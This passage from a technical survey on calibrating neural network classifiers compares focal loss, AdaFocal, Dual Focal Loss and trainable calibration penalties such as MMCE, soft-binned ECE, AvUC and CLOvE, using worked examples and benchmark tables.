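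The schedule has less effect than its derivation suggests. At $p = 0.1$, raising $\gamma$ from 3 to 5 increases $g$ only from 1.29 to 1.35, and for $p$ between about 0.13 and 0.2 it lowers $g$. In the experiments below, the ECEs of FLSD-53 and a fixed $\gamma$ of 3 were within one percentage point for all nine image networks. The schedule made a larger difference on text.

### Results on in-distribution data

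Mukhoti and colleagues compared six losses, including label smoothing, on eleven pairings of dataset and network. They trained four architectures on each of the two CIFAR datasets, a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet and a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. They also trained a Tree-LSTM, which follows the grammatical structure of a sentence, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. On CIFAR, they trained for 350 epochs on 45,000 images and held out 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They chose each temperature by searching in steps of 0.1 for the lowest validation ECE. The results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 are typical of the harder image tasks.

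| Training loss | ECE before scaling (%) | ECE after scaling (%) | Temperature | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| MMCE, a penalty on estimated calibration error | 15.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 23.2 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 23.4 |
| Brier score | 6.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 23.4 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 22.8 |
| FLSD-53 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 23.2 |

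Before scaling, FLSD-53 removed about three quarters of the calibration error without reducing accuracy. After scaling, its ECE advantage over cross-entropy shrank from 13 points to 1.4. The advantage also shrank elsewhere. FLSD-53 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on ten of the eleven pairings before scaling and on all eleven afterwards, but the remaining gaps on CIFAR-10 were between 0.02 and 0.4 points.

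Focal loss had an advantage over training a cross-entropy network and stopping early. On CIFAR-10, stopping a ResNet-50 at its best validation ECE gave a test ECE of 1.69%, but raised its error from 4.95% to 7.34%. The FLSD-53 network, trained to the end, had an ECE of 1.55% and an error of 4.98%.

Focal-loss networks also need a smaller correction, so they keep more of their very confident predictions after temperature scaling. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the share of test images with confidence above 0.99 fell from 97% to 11.5% after scaling with a temperature of 2.8. With focal loss, the share fell from 61% to 31%, and 99.7% of the predictions still above 0.99 were correct.

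### When focal loss makes calibration worse

On SST, cross-entropy had an ECE of 7.4% before temperature scaling, while focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ had 16.1% and FLSD-53 had 9.2%. The $\gamma = 3$ network was badly underconfident, since its best temperature was 0.5, which doubles the logits. After scaling, its ECE was 1.8%, better than the 2.6% for cross-entropy. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 would have avoided the problem, with an ECE of 3.1% before scaling.

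A larger failure appeared on ImageNet, which Mukhoti and colleagues had not tested. *AdaFocal* (Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley, 2022) reports averages over five runs for each of three networks, with ECE computed using bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

| ImageNet network | Cross-entropy, ECE (%) | Cross-entropy, scaled | FLSD-53, ECE (%) | FLSD-53, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
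| ResNet-110 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 2.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 2.2 |

The cross-entropy networks were already well calibrated or slightly underconfident, so FLSD-53 had no overconfidence to remove. The FLSD-53 networks needed temperatures of 0.70 to 0.74, were still worse calibrated after temperature scaling, and had error rates 1.3 to 1.5 points higher.

How much focal loss helps seems to depend on how overconfident the network would be without it. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) varied this in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* by changing network and dataset size. On CIFAR-10, the best $\gamma$ was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. With a tenth of the training data, the best value for the 110-layer network rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets make memorisation easier, so they need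 a stronger correction. On most of 30 further datasets, cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss.

*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reports that on one version of CIFAR-100, more recent architectures trained with focal loss were worse calibrated than the uncorrected baseline, and that the effect of focal loss depended heavily on the architecture.

### Why focal loss is not a proper loss

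With one-hot labels and a memorised training set, both cross-entropy and focal loss are lowest when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 1. They differ when the labels are uncertain. Komisarenko and Kull give the example of 100 training points with identical features, of which 80 are positive and 20 negative. Total cross-entropy over these points is lowest when the network predicts a 0.8 probability of the positive class, while focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at around 0.62. For other values of $\gamma$, the minimum can fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8.

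The gradient factor $g$ explains the difference. Suppose class $k$ has a true probability of $\eta_k$ and the network outputs $q_k$. The expected focal loss is $-\sum_k \eta_k (1-q_k)^\gamma \log q_k$. At its minimum, shifting a little probability from one class to another must make no difference, so $\eta_k\, g(q_k,\gamma)/q_k$ must be the same for every class. Rearranging gives

$$\eta_k = \frac{q_k / g(q_k,\gamma)}{\sum_j q_j / g(q_j,\gamma)}$$

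For cross-entropy, $g$ is always 1 and the output equals the true probability. For focal loss, $g$ is small for a confident class and larger for an unlikely one, so the output understates the confident class's probability. In the example, $g$ is 0.37 for the output of 0.62 and 0.84 for the output of 0.38. Dividing each output by its $g$ and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.79 and 0.21, which are the true probabilities up to rounding.

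Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived this formula and proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any $\gamma$ above 0. They also proved that its minimiser ranks the classes in the correct order, so an ideally trained network still makes the most accurate predictions possible. Such a network is underconfident whenever its confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. In two-class problems, this covers every confidence except 0.5 and 1.

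With many classes, the minimiser can also be overconfident when every probability is small. For instance, with 1,000 classes and $\gamma = 1$, the minimiser outputs 0.10 when the true top probability is 0.09 and the other classes share the rest equally. This exception matters little for predictions that anyone would act on, but it contradicts a proposition by Komisarenko and Kull that undoing the distortion never lowers the top probability.

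The formula has no fitted parameters, so it can serve as a correction after training. On a synthetic task with three classes and known probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it recovered the probabilities almost exactly, while temperature scaling left a large gap. On real images, whether it helped depended on whether the network had come close to the minimiser. It improved ECE on SVHN, a large dataset of house numbers, but worsened it for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The ResNet had presumably memorised its labels and become overconfident, and the formula, by raising confidence further, removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting this.

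### A temperature built into training

Komisarenko and Kull used the same formula to explain why focal loss often works. They proved that focal loss is equivalent to applying a fixed map that raises the network's confidence and then scoring the result with a proper loss. The map acts as an extra final layer during training but is not applied at test time, so the user sees the lower confidences that went into it.

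The map is close to temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For two classes, they showed that it always lies between scaling with $T = 1/(\gamma+1)$ and scaling with

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma + 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\gamma+1)}$$

A $\gamma$ of 3 thus corresponds to a temperature between 0.25 and 0.30. If training drives the confidence after the map to 0.999, the confidence before it is only about 0.87. For three or four classes the match is looser, with errors of up to 8 percentage points at high $\gamma$, and the equivalent temperature is closer to 1. This difference may partly explain why $\gamma = 3$ was too strong on SST, which has only two classes.

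On this account, much of the calibration gain comes from two errors that cancel. A proper loss calibrates a network on its training data but leaves it overconfident on test data, typically requiring a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to correct. At common values of $\gamma$, focal loss builds in a temperature of about 0.4 to 0.5 in the opposite direction, so the product of the two temperatures is about 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues had already suggested such a "sweet spot". The loss does not measure how overconfident the network is, which fits the ImageNet result.

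If cancellation fully explained the benefit of focal loss, temperature scaling would give a cross-entropy network the same benefit. Komisarenko and Kull tested ResNet-50s with five random seeds, choosing each temperature on validation data.

| ECE after temperature scaling (%) | Cross-entropy | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 3$ | $\gamma = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 0.66 |
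| CIFAR-100 | 3.01 | 1.66 | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.57 | 3.27 | 2.21 | 1.01 |

On CIFAR-10, the common settings of focal loss bring no gain beyond that of temperature scaling. On the harder CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, focal loss remains clearly better after scaling, so it must also change the network in some way that a single temperature cannot reproduce. Test cross-entropy, a proper loss that needs no bins, shows a similar pattern. With $\gamma = 3$ and a temperature fitted for this measure, it fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.21 to 2.04 on Tiny-ImageNet, but rose from 0.16 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10.

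Part of focal loss's remaining lead can be matched without focal training. Komisarenko and Kull combined their map with temperature scaling to form a correction with two fitted parameters. Applied to the cross-entropy networks, it lowered ECE from 3.01% to 2.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.57% to 3.66% on Tiny-ImageNet. Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ and ordinary temperature scaling still had lower ECE on both datasets.

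### AdaFocal: adjusting $\gamma$ during training

A fixed $\gamma$ can be too strong for some of a network's predictions and too weak for others. Ghosh and colleagues sorted a ResNet-50's validation predictions on CIFAR-10 by confidence into 15 bins of equal size. In the lowest bin, a $\gamma$ of 4 or 5 gave good calibration, while 3 left the network overconfident. In a middle bin, 3 was about right and the higher values made the network underconfident.

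Their method, AdaFocal, gives each bin $b$ its own $\gamma$ and updates it after every epoch:

$$\gamma_b \leftarrow \gamma_b \cdot e^{\,C_b - A_b}$$

Here $C_b$ and $A_b$ are the mean confidence and accuracy in bin $b$ on validation data. Each training example uses the $\gamma$ of the bin that contains the probability of its correct class. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10, $\gamma$ grows by about 10% per epoch, and it stops changing only when the two are equal. The method relies on training and validation confidences moving together within a bin, which Ghosh and colleagues checked on several networks.

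Even $\gamma = 0$ leaves some networks underconfident, so when a bin's $\gamma$ falls below 0.2, AdaFocal switches to an inverse focal loss, $-(1+p)^{|\gamma|}\log p$. This loss gives confident examples more weight and raises their probabilities further. On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ ended near 1 in the high-confidence bins and near its cap of 20 in the low-confidence ones. On ImageNet, all but the top bin switched to the inverse loss.

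Before temperature scaling, AdaFocal had the lowest ECE in 14 of 15 dataset-network pairs. AdaFocal uses validation labels throughout training, so it is fairer to compare it with temperature-scaled networks. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, AdaFocal had an ECE of 1.4%, against 3.7% for scaled cross-entropy and 3.0% for scaled FLSD-53. On ImageNet, AdaFocal and scaled cross-entropy were about level, with ECEs of 1.9% and 1.5% respectively for the ResNet-50, and 1.5% and 1.8% for the DenseNet.

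Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce these scores, even after corresponding with the method's inventors. In their runs, AdaFocal with temperature scaling had an ECE of 2.96% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as cross-entropy, and 1.80% on CIFAR-10, worse than cross-entropy's 1.03%. They suspect that a small difference in set-up, such as the exact weight decay, explains the discrepancy. If they are right, AdaFocal would be much less practical, because its calibration would be so sensitive to its settings.

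### Dual Focal Loss: adding the runner-up

Tao and colleagues address underconfidence without validation feedback. They point out that focal loss depends only on the probability of the correct class and ignores how the rest is distributed. Their Dual Focal Loss adds $p_j$, the largest probability that is smaller than the correct class's own:

$$-(1 - p + p_j)^\gamma \log p$$

Suppose there are ten classes, $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 3$. Focal loss is 0.09 regardless of how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. Dual Focal Loss is 0.12 if they share it equally and 0.67 if one of them has 0.49. The extra term keeps the weight high while a close rival remains, so training continues to widen the gap after focal loss would have nearly stopped. The loss is still not proper, but Tao and colleagues show that its minimiser is underconfident over a smaller range of outputs than focal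 loss's.

In their experiments with a single random seed, the best temperature was 1.0 for all ten pairings of dataset and network, so temperature scaling changed nothing. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE was 1.1%, compared with 4.5% for FLSD-53 before scaling and 2.0% after. Scaled FLSD-53 was better on two of the ten pairings, both on CIFAR-100.

The runner-up's probability, $p_j$, does more than raise the weight of every example. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 1.55% to 0.46%, while replacing it with a constant 0.1 lowered the ECE only to 1.15%, and a constant 0.2 raised it to 2.10%. These calibration tests covered the CIFAR datasets, Tiny-ImageNet and 20 Newsgroups, but not ImageNet. Cross-entropy leaves so little overconfidence on ImageNet that a loss with a fixed $\gamma$ and no feedback could make the model underconfident, as FLSD-53 did.

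## Penalties on calibration error itself

Label smoothing and focal loss, in their basic forms, act with a fixed strength whether or not a network is overconfident. A penalty on calibration error instead estimates the gap between confidence and accuracy during training and adds it to the loss:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \cdot \text{estimated calibration error}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between cross-entropy and the calibration penalty. Cross-entropy has to stay in the loss because a classifier can have no calibration error and still be useless.

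### Why ECE cannot be the penalty

Binning makes ECE hard to minimize by gradient descent, which relies on the derivative of the loss with respect to each confidence. A small change in a prediction's confidence either leaves it in its bin or moves it to the next one, so the derivative of bin membership is zero inside a bin and undefined at the boundary.

As a result, ECE can jump when a prediction's confidence crosses a bin boundary. In the three-bin example used earlier to define ECE, suppose one wrong prediction in the lowest bin has a confidence just below 1/3. Nudging it over the boundary raises the ECE from 0.115 to 0.122, a rise that could not have been predicted from any derivative taken beforehand.

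### MMCE: comparing predictions in pairs

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replaced the bins with a kernel, a function that measures how close two confidences are. For a batch of $m$ predictions, their maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is the square root of

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j)$$

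Here $r_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel is $k(a,b) = e^{-|a-b|/0.4}$, which is 1 for equal confidences and 0.29 for confidences that are 0.5 apart. It varies smoothly, so there are no bin boundaries.

For example, a batch might contain two predictions, one correct with confidence 0.9 and one incorrect with confidence 0.8. Their errors $c - r$ are 0.1 and −0.8, and the kernel between them is $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$. In the sum over all ordered pairs, pairing each prediction with itself contributes 0.01 and 0.64, and pairing the two with each other contributes −0.062 in each order. The total is 0.525. Dividing by the four pairs gives an MMCE² of about 0.13, so MMCE is about 0.36.

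The negative mixed pairs let errors of opposite sign cancel, much as they do inside a bin. If both predictions had a confidence of 0.5, their errors would be 0.5 and −0.5, the kernel would be 1, and MMCE would be zero, as it should be when half of the predictions made at 0.5 are right.

Pairing also changes which way training moves a prediction's confidence. Cross-entropy treats examples separately and would keep raising the correct prediction's confidence from 0.9 towards 1. The derivative of MMCE² with respect to that confidence is about +0.34, because another prediction with similar confidence is wrong, so minimising the penalty lowers it. Kumar and colleagues describe the same effect for one misclassified example at 0.99, which pulls down the confidence of all the correct predictions near 1.

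Over the whole data distribution, MMCE is provably zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier. With the chosen kernel, it also never exceeds the ideal, unbinned ECE. A batch of about 100 examples gives a good enough estimate. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, but training took at most 10% longer. The gradient passes through the confidences but not through the choice of predicted class, which is discrete.

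The batch estimate is biased upwards because it includes self-pairs, which can never be negative. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) note this bias in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* and give unbiased versions. In the example above, leaving out the self-pairs would make the estimate −0.06. The bias does little harm in training, because a self-pair is a squared error, and its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true chance of being right.

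More seriously, MMCE measures calibration only for the confidence of the predicted class. Widmann and colleagues generalised it to the full set of class probabilities, and *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) developed trainable kernel measures that also cover regression.

### Reweighting, and the original results

A network makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on test data, so mistakes have too little influence on the penalty. The version that Kumar and colleagues preferred gives correct and incorrect predictions equal total weight by dividing each group's calibration errors by the number of predictions in that group.

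Reweighting changes which confidences minimise the penalty. If a batch has ten predictions at 0.8 and eight are right, the predictions are calibrated and the unweighted MMCE is zero. The reweighted version adds the average error for the right predictions, 0.2, to the average for the wrong ones, −0.8, so the squared penalty is $(-0.6)^2 = 0.36$. If all ten predictions have the same confidence, this penalty is zero only when that confidence is 0.5. The proof that zero means perfect calibration therefore does not apply to the reweighted penalty, which favours underconfidence on the training data. Like label smoothing and focal loss, it can help when this underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that appears on test data.

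On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from reweighting. For a ResNet-110, ECE was 4.6% with cross-entropy, 4.1% with the unweighted penalty and about 1.1% with the reweighted one. Kumar and colleagues also tried a more direct penalty, which estimated the accuracy at each confidence as a kernel-weighted average and penalised the squared difference between the two. With this penalty, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 4.9%, slightly worse than the 4.3% without it. They suspect that the kernels in the denominator make the penalty hard to minimise by gradient descent.

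The table shows their results on images, using the reweighted version.

| Dataset and network | Plain, ECE (%) | Plain, scaled | MMCE, ECE (%) | MMCE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 15.0 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
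| Birds (200 species), Inception-v3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

MMCE lowered ECE on all eleven pairings of dataset and network, which included text and motion-sensor data, and never reduced accuracy by more than half a point. Used alone, temperature scaling was stronger than MMCE, giving a lower ECE on seven of the ten pairings that allow the comparison. Combining the two gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling alone on seven of ten pairings, sometimes by very little.

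Kumar and colleagues argued for MMCE mainly because it keeps more of the highly confident predictions than other calibration methods do. On CIFAR-10, the plain ResNet-110 gave 89% of test images a confidence above 0.99, but only 97.7% of those predictions were right. Temperature scaling cut the share to 40% and an entropy penalty cut it to 7%. MMCE cut it only to 72%, and 99.7% of those predictions were right. A large share of reliable, highly confident predictions is useful where only near-certain predictions can skip a manual check.

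### Soft-binned ECE

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins but let each prediction belong to several at once. If bin $j$ has its centre at $\xi_j$, a prediction with confidence $c$ belongs to it with weight

$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/T}}{\sum_l e^{-(c-\xi_l)^2/T}}$$

The parameter $T$ controls how much the bins overlap. With three equal bins, the centres are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. At $T = 0.01$, a prediction at 0.7 is 90% in the top bin and 10% in the middle one. At 2/3, the boundary between these two bins, the split is even, and the weights change smoothly as a prediction crosses it. As $T$ approaches zero, the weights approach the all-or-nothing membership of ordinary ECE.

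The rest of the calculation follows ordinary ECE. The size of each bin is the sum of its membership weights, and its mean confidence and accuracy are averages with the same weights. The penalty is then

$$\Big(\sum_j \frac{S_j}{N}\,|A_j - C_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $S_j$, $A_j$ and $C_j$ are the size, accuracy and mean confidence of bin $j$, and $N$ is the number of predictions. Setting $p = 1$ gives a soft version of the usual ECE, while $p = 2$ puts more weight on large gaps. A variant compares $A_j$ with each individual confidence instead of the bin's mean, so that an overconfident and an underconfident prediction in one bin cannot hide each other.

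The accuracy in this formula still depends on a discrete choice of class. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) makes the accuracy differentiable too. On both CIFAR datasets, its measure, DECE, tracked ordinary ECE more closely than the soft-binned measure did. The paper also uses DECE differently, as the objective for learning how much label smoothing to apply.

Soft bins can also help after training. Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature for temperature scaling by minimising soft-binned ECE instead of cross-entropy. This usually helped on CIFAR, but for the plain ImageNet network it gave an ECE of 3.3%, compared with 2.2% using cross-entropy. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses soft-binned ECE to fit a more flexible correction. It reports that the standard version oscillates late in the fitting and that smoothing the absolute value avoids this.

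### Accuracy versus uncertainty

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, start from a different requirement, that a network should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. They call a prediction uncertain if its entropy exceeds a threshold. Every prediction in a batch is then accurate or inaccurate, and certain or uncertain, which gives four counts: $n_{AC}$, $n_{AU}$, $n_{IC}$ and $n_{IU}$. The accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration loss, AvUC, is

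$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\Big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. If seven of ten predictions are accurate and certain, and one falls into each of the other three combinations, the share is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22.

Counts have no useful derivative, so Krishnan and Tickoo replace each one with a sum of smooth terms. For instance, an inaccurate but certain prediction with confidence $p$ and entropy $h$ adds $(1-p)(1-\tanh h)$ to $n_{IC}$. They train without the penalty for a few epochs, then set the entropy threshold halfway between the mean entropies of accurate and inaccurate predictions. Their experiments used Bayesian networks trained by variational inference, which learn a distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each.

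AvUC rewards separating right predictions from wrong ones, which is closer to error ranking, so strictly it does not measure calibration error. If a classifier makes all its right predictions at 0.9 confidence and all its wrong ones at 0.5, with the threshold in between, its AvUC is zero, even though its confidence is off by 0.1 in the first group and by 0.5 in the second.

Karandikar and colleagues found that AvUC also has a flaw in ordinary networks. A wrong two-class prediction with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.069 to $n_{IC}$. Raising its confidence to 0.99 shrinks the factor $1-p$ and reduces that contribution to 0.009, so the loss falls although the prediction has become more overconfident. The factor $p$ in $n_{AU}$ likewise rewards lowering the confidence of correct but uncertain predictions. When Karandikar and colleagues blocked the gradient through these factors, ECE improved in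 many settings. On CIFAR-100 with focal loss as the main loss, for example, it fell from 5.7% to 3.4%.

Their soft AvUC removes the factors altogether and replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. It divides the entropy by its maximum, $\ln K$, to get a value $h^*$ between 0 and 1, and defines the degree of uncertainty as

$$t(h^*) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{h^*(1-\kappa)}{(1-h^*)\,\kappa}\Big)$$

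The degree of uncertainty $t$ is 0.5 when $h^*$ equals the threshold $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $T = 0.1$, $t$ is 0.02 at $h^* = 0.4$ and 0.98 at $h^* = 0.6$. Each correct prediction now adds $t \tanh h$ to $n_{AU}$ and $(1-t)(1-\tanh h)$ to $n_{AC}$. Each wrong prediction adds the same two quantities to $n_{IU}$ and $n_{IC}$. The loss formula is unchanged. Making a wrong prediction more confident now always raises $n_{IC}$.

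Karandikar and colleagues compared the penalties on three image datasets, averaging ten runs. Their ECE squares the gaps and uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, which gives larger values than the usual definition. (The plain CIFAR-100 network below has an ECE of 6.9% by the usual definition.)

| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE, scaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 78.7 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
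| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 77.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 78.3 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 78.6 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss + soft AvUC | 78.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 75.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 75.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + soft-binned ECE | 74.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + soft AvUC | 75.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

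On CIFAR-100, focal loss with soft AvUC was much better calibrated than any temperature-scaled model, and applying temperature scaling to it made its calibration worse. On ImageNet, the penalties barely improved on a plain network with temperature scaling. They also take more work to set up. MMCE needs a kernel width, soft-binned ECE needs a number of bins and a softness, and soft AvUC needs a threshold and a softness, as *ESD* (2023) points out in proposing a penalty without these settings. Each of these three also needs a weight $\lambda$.

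### When the training set has no mistakes left

All these penalties are weakened by large networks' tendency to memorise their training data. If every training prediction is right and has a confidence near 1, the network is almost perfectly calibrated on that data, and the penalty has nothing to correct. It can even make matters worse by pushing confidences further towards 1. When every $c_i$ equals 1, MMCE² becomes an average of $(1-r_i)(1-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j)$, which reaches zero only when every confidence reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that at 100% training accuracy MMCE works in the same direction as cross-entropy and cannot prevent overfitting.

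Karandikar and colleagues compared standard ECE on training and test sets. With cross-entropy, ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.05% on the training set and 2.66% on the test set. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.45% and 6.88%. ImageNet is too large to memorise so easily, and its training ECE of 4.34% was higher than its test ECE of 3.35%. With focal loss on CIFAR-100, training ECE was 9.18%. This leaves calibration error for a penalty to correct during training, which may be why the soft penalties did so well in combination with focal loss.

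To deal with memorised data, they use interleaved training, which splits the training set into a large part and a smaller held-out part. In each epoch, the network first trains with cross-entropy on the large part and then with the calibration penalty on the held-out part. Because the network never trains with cross-entropy on the held-out examples, it still makes mistakes on them, and these mistakes give the penalty a training signal.

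For cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-100, interleaving with soft-binned ECE lowered test ECE from 9.1% to 6.9%, and interleaving with soft AvUC lowered it to 6.1%. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose slightly, from 5.6% to 5.8% and 5.9% respectively. After temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, ECE was 5.4% for the plain network, 3.2% with soft-binned ECE and 9.1% with soft AvUC. Interleaving also leaves fewer examples for cross-entropy training. Karandikar and colleagues recommend it when it improves ECE on separate calibration data or, if there are none, when the training ECE is suspiciously low, for instance below 1%.

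Even if the network later memorises the training set, the penalties can still help early in training, while it makes mistakes on the training batches. In the same experiments, adding MMCE to cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 reduced ECE from 5.6% to 1.6%. But the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Kumar and colleagues cut the ECE of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 by almost two thirds, while Mukhoti and colleagues, with a larger ResNet-50, cut it by only about an eighth.

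### Calibration in every training domain

A penalty computed on even a held-out part of the training set carries no information about shift, because that part comes from the same source as the rest. When Karandikar and colleagues tested on corrupted CIFAR images, the soft penalties lost their lead over MMCE and focal loss. One way to supply the missing information is to use training data from several sources, or domains, and require calibration in each.

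*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) motivates this with an example. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and the true rate is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. If the hospitals are equally large, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But the difference suggests that it relies on a feature whose link to the illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays. In a third hospital, that link might be even weaker, or reversed.

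The CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) penalty computes MMCE separately in each training domain and sums the results, so errors from different domains, such as hospitals, cannot cancel each other out.

Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in enough domains removes such unstable features, under these assumptions:

- The label has two values, with the same frequencies in every domain.
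- The features follow a normal distribution within each class. Some have the same distribution in every domain, while the means and covariances of the others, the $d$ spurious features, vary.
- The classifier is linear, meaning that it passes a weighted sum of the features through an invertible function such as the sigmoid.
- There are more than $2d$ training domains, and they differ enough from one another. (The exact condition, called general position, fails only for a set of domains with measure zero.)

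If such a classifier is perfectly calibrated in every training domain, its weights on the spurious features are all zero, so it is also calibrated in any new domain of the same kind.

These conditions are demanding, since ten spurious features require 21 domains and the proof assumes unlimited data from each. The proof also excludes domains that directly change how common the label is, as when an illness is more frequent at one hospital for reasons the features do not capture. Wald and colleagues describe the theory as a motivation for the method, not a full justification.

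Their experiments used WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts. They fine-tuned the top layers of trained networks with CLOvE and compared this with isotonic regression, a post-hoc method that maps old probabilities to new ones through a non-decreasing function. They fitted that function either on the pooled data or by minimising the squared error in the worst domain. The table shows accuracy, averaged over four runs, for networks that began with ordinary training.

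| Test | Original (%) | Isotonic, pooled (%) | Isotonic, worst domain (%) | CLOvE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, satellite images: worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides: unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |

CLOvE also improved networks first trained with two methods designed for domain shift. The gain on FMoW is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was under 2 points. The gain on Camelyon17 is much less certain because the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points.

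These results concern accuracy, and the WILDS tables do not report ECE on the unseen domains. The results support the idea that calibration across domains discourages spurious features, but they are only indirect evidence that confidence stays accurate after a shift. Calibration across domains may be just as useful for choosing between models. Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which color is misleading. Across these networks, average ECE on held-out data from the training domains correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the shifted test set.

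### Simulated shifts

Many datasets come from a single source, so Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, create artificial shifts. They keep the classifier fixed and use these shifts to train a second network that determines when to withhold the classifier's confidence.

This second network, the selector, is meant to reject inputs on which the confidence is unreliable, not necessarily those on which it is low. For example, if the classifier predicts a 30% risk of cancer, the selector should accept the estimate when the patient's true risk is 30%, but reject it when the scan comes from an unfamiliar machine and the true rate for such scans is 50%.

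Training the selector takes four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random perturbations, such as chains of rotations and contrast changes.
2. Apply each one to the training images, which produces several shifted datasets.
3. Run the fixed classifier on them and, optionally, keep only the datasets with the worst calibration among the accepted predictions.
4. Update the selector to lower a version of MMCE that counts each prediction in proportion to how strongly the selector accepts it.

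Another term in the loss keeps the selector from rejecting everything. The selector is small and takes as input the classifier's probabilities and several scores of how unusual the image looks. After training, a threshold on its output sets the share of images to accept.

In step 4, Fisch and colleagues minimise an upper bound on their measure because the measure itself is hard to estimate. The bound replaces each signed error with its absolute value raised to a power, here 2, so errors no longer cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.8 then has an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99. Minimising the bound therefore somewhat favours confident predictions over less confident ones that are equally well calibrated.

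Fisch and colleagues tested the selector on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, whose corruptions were not among the training perturbations, and on lung scans. They report that calibration error, averaged over different shares of accepted inputs, was 18% to 25% lower than with simple rules such as accepting the most confident predictions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a selector trained without perturbations gave moderate gains, and adding the perturbations improved it considerably.

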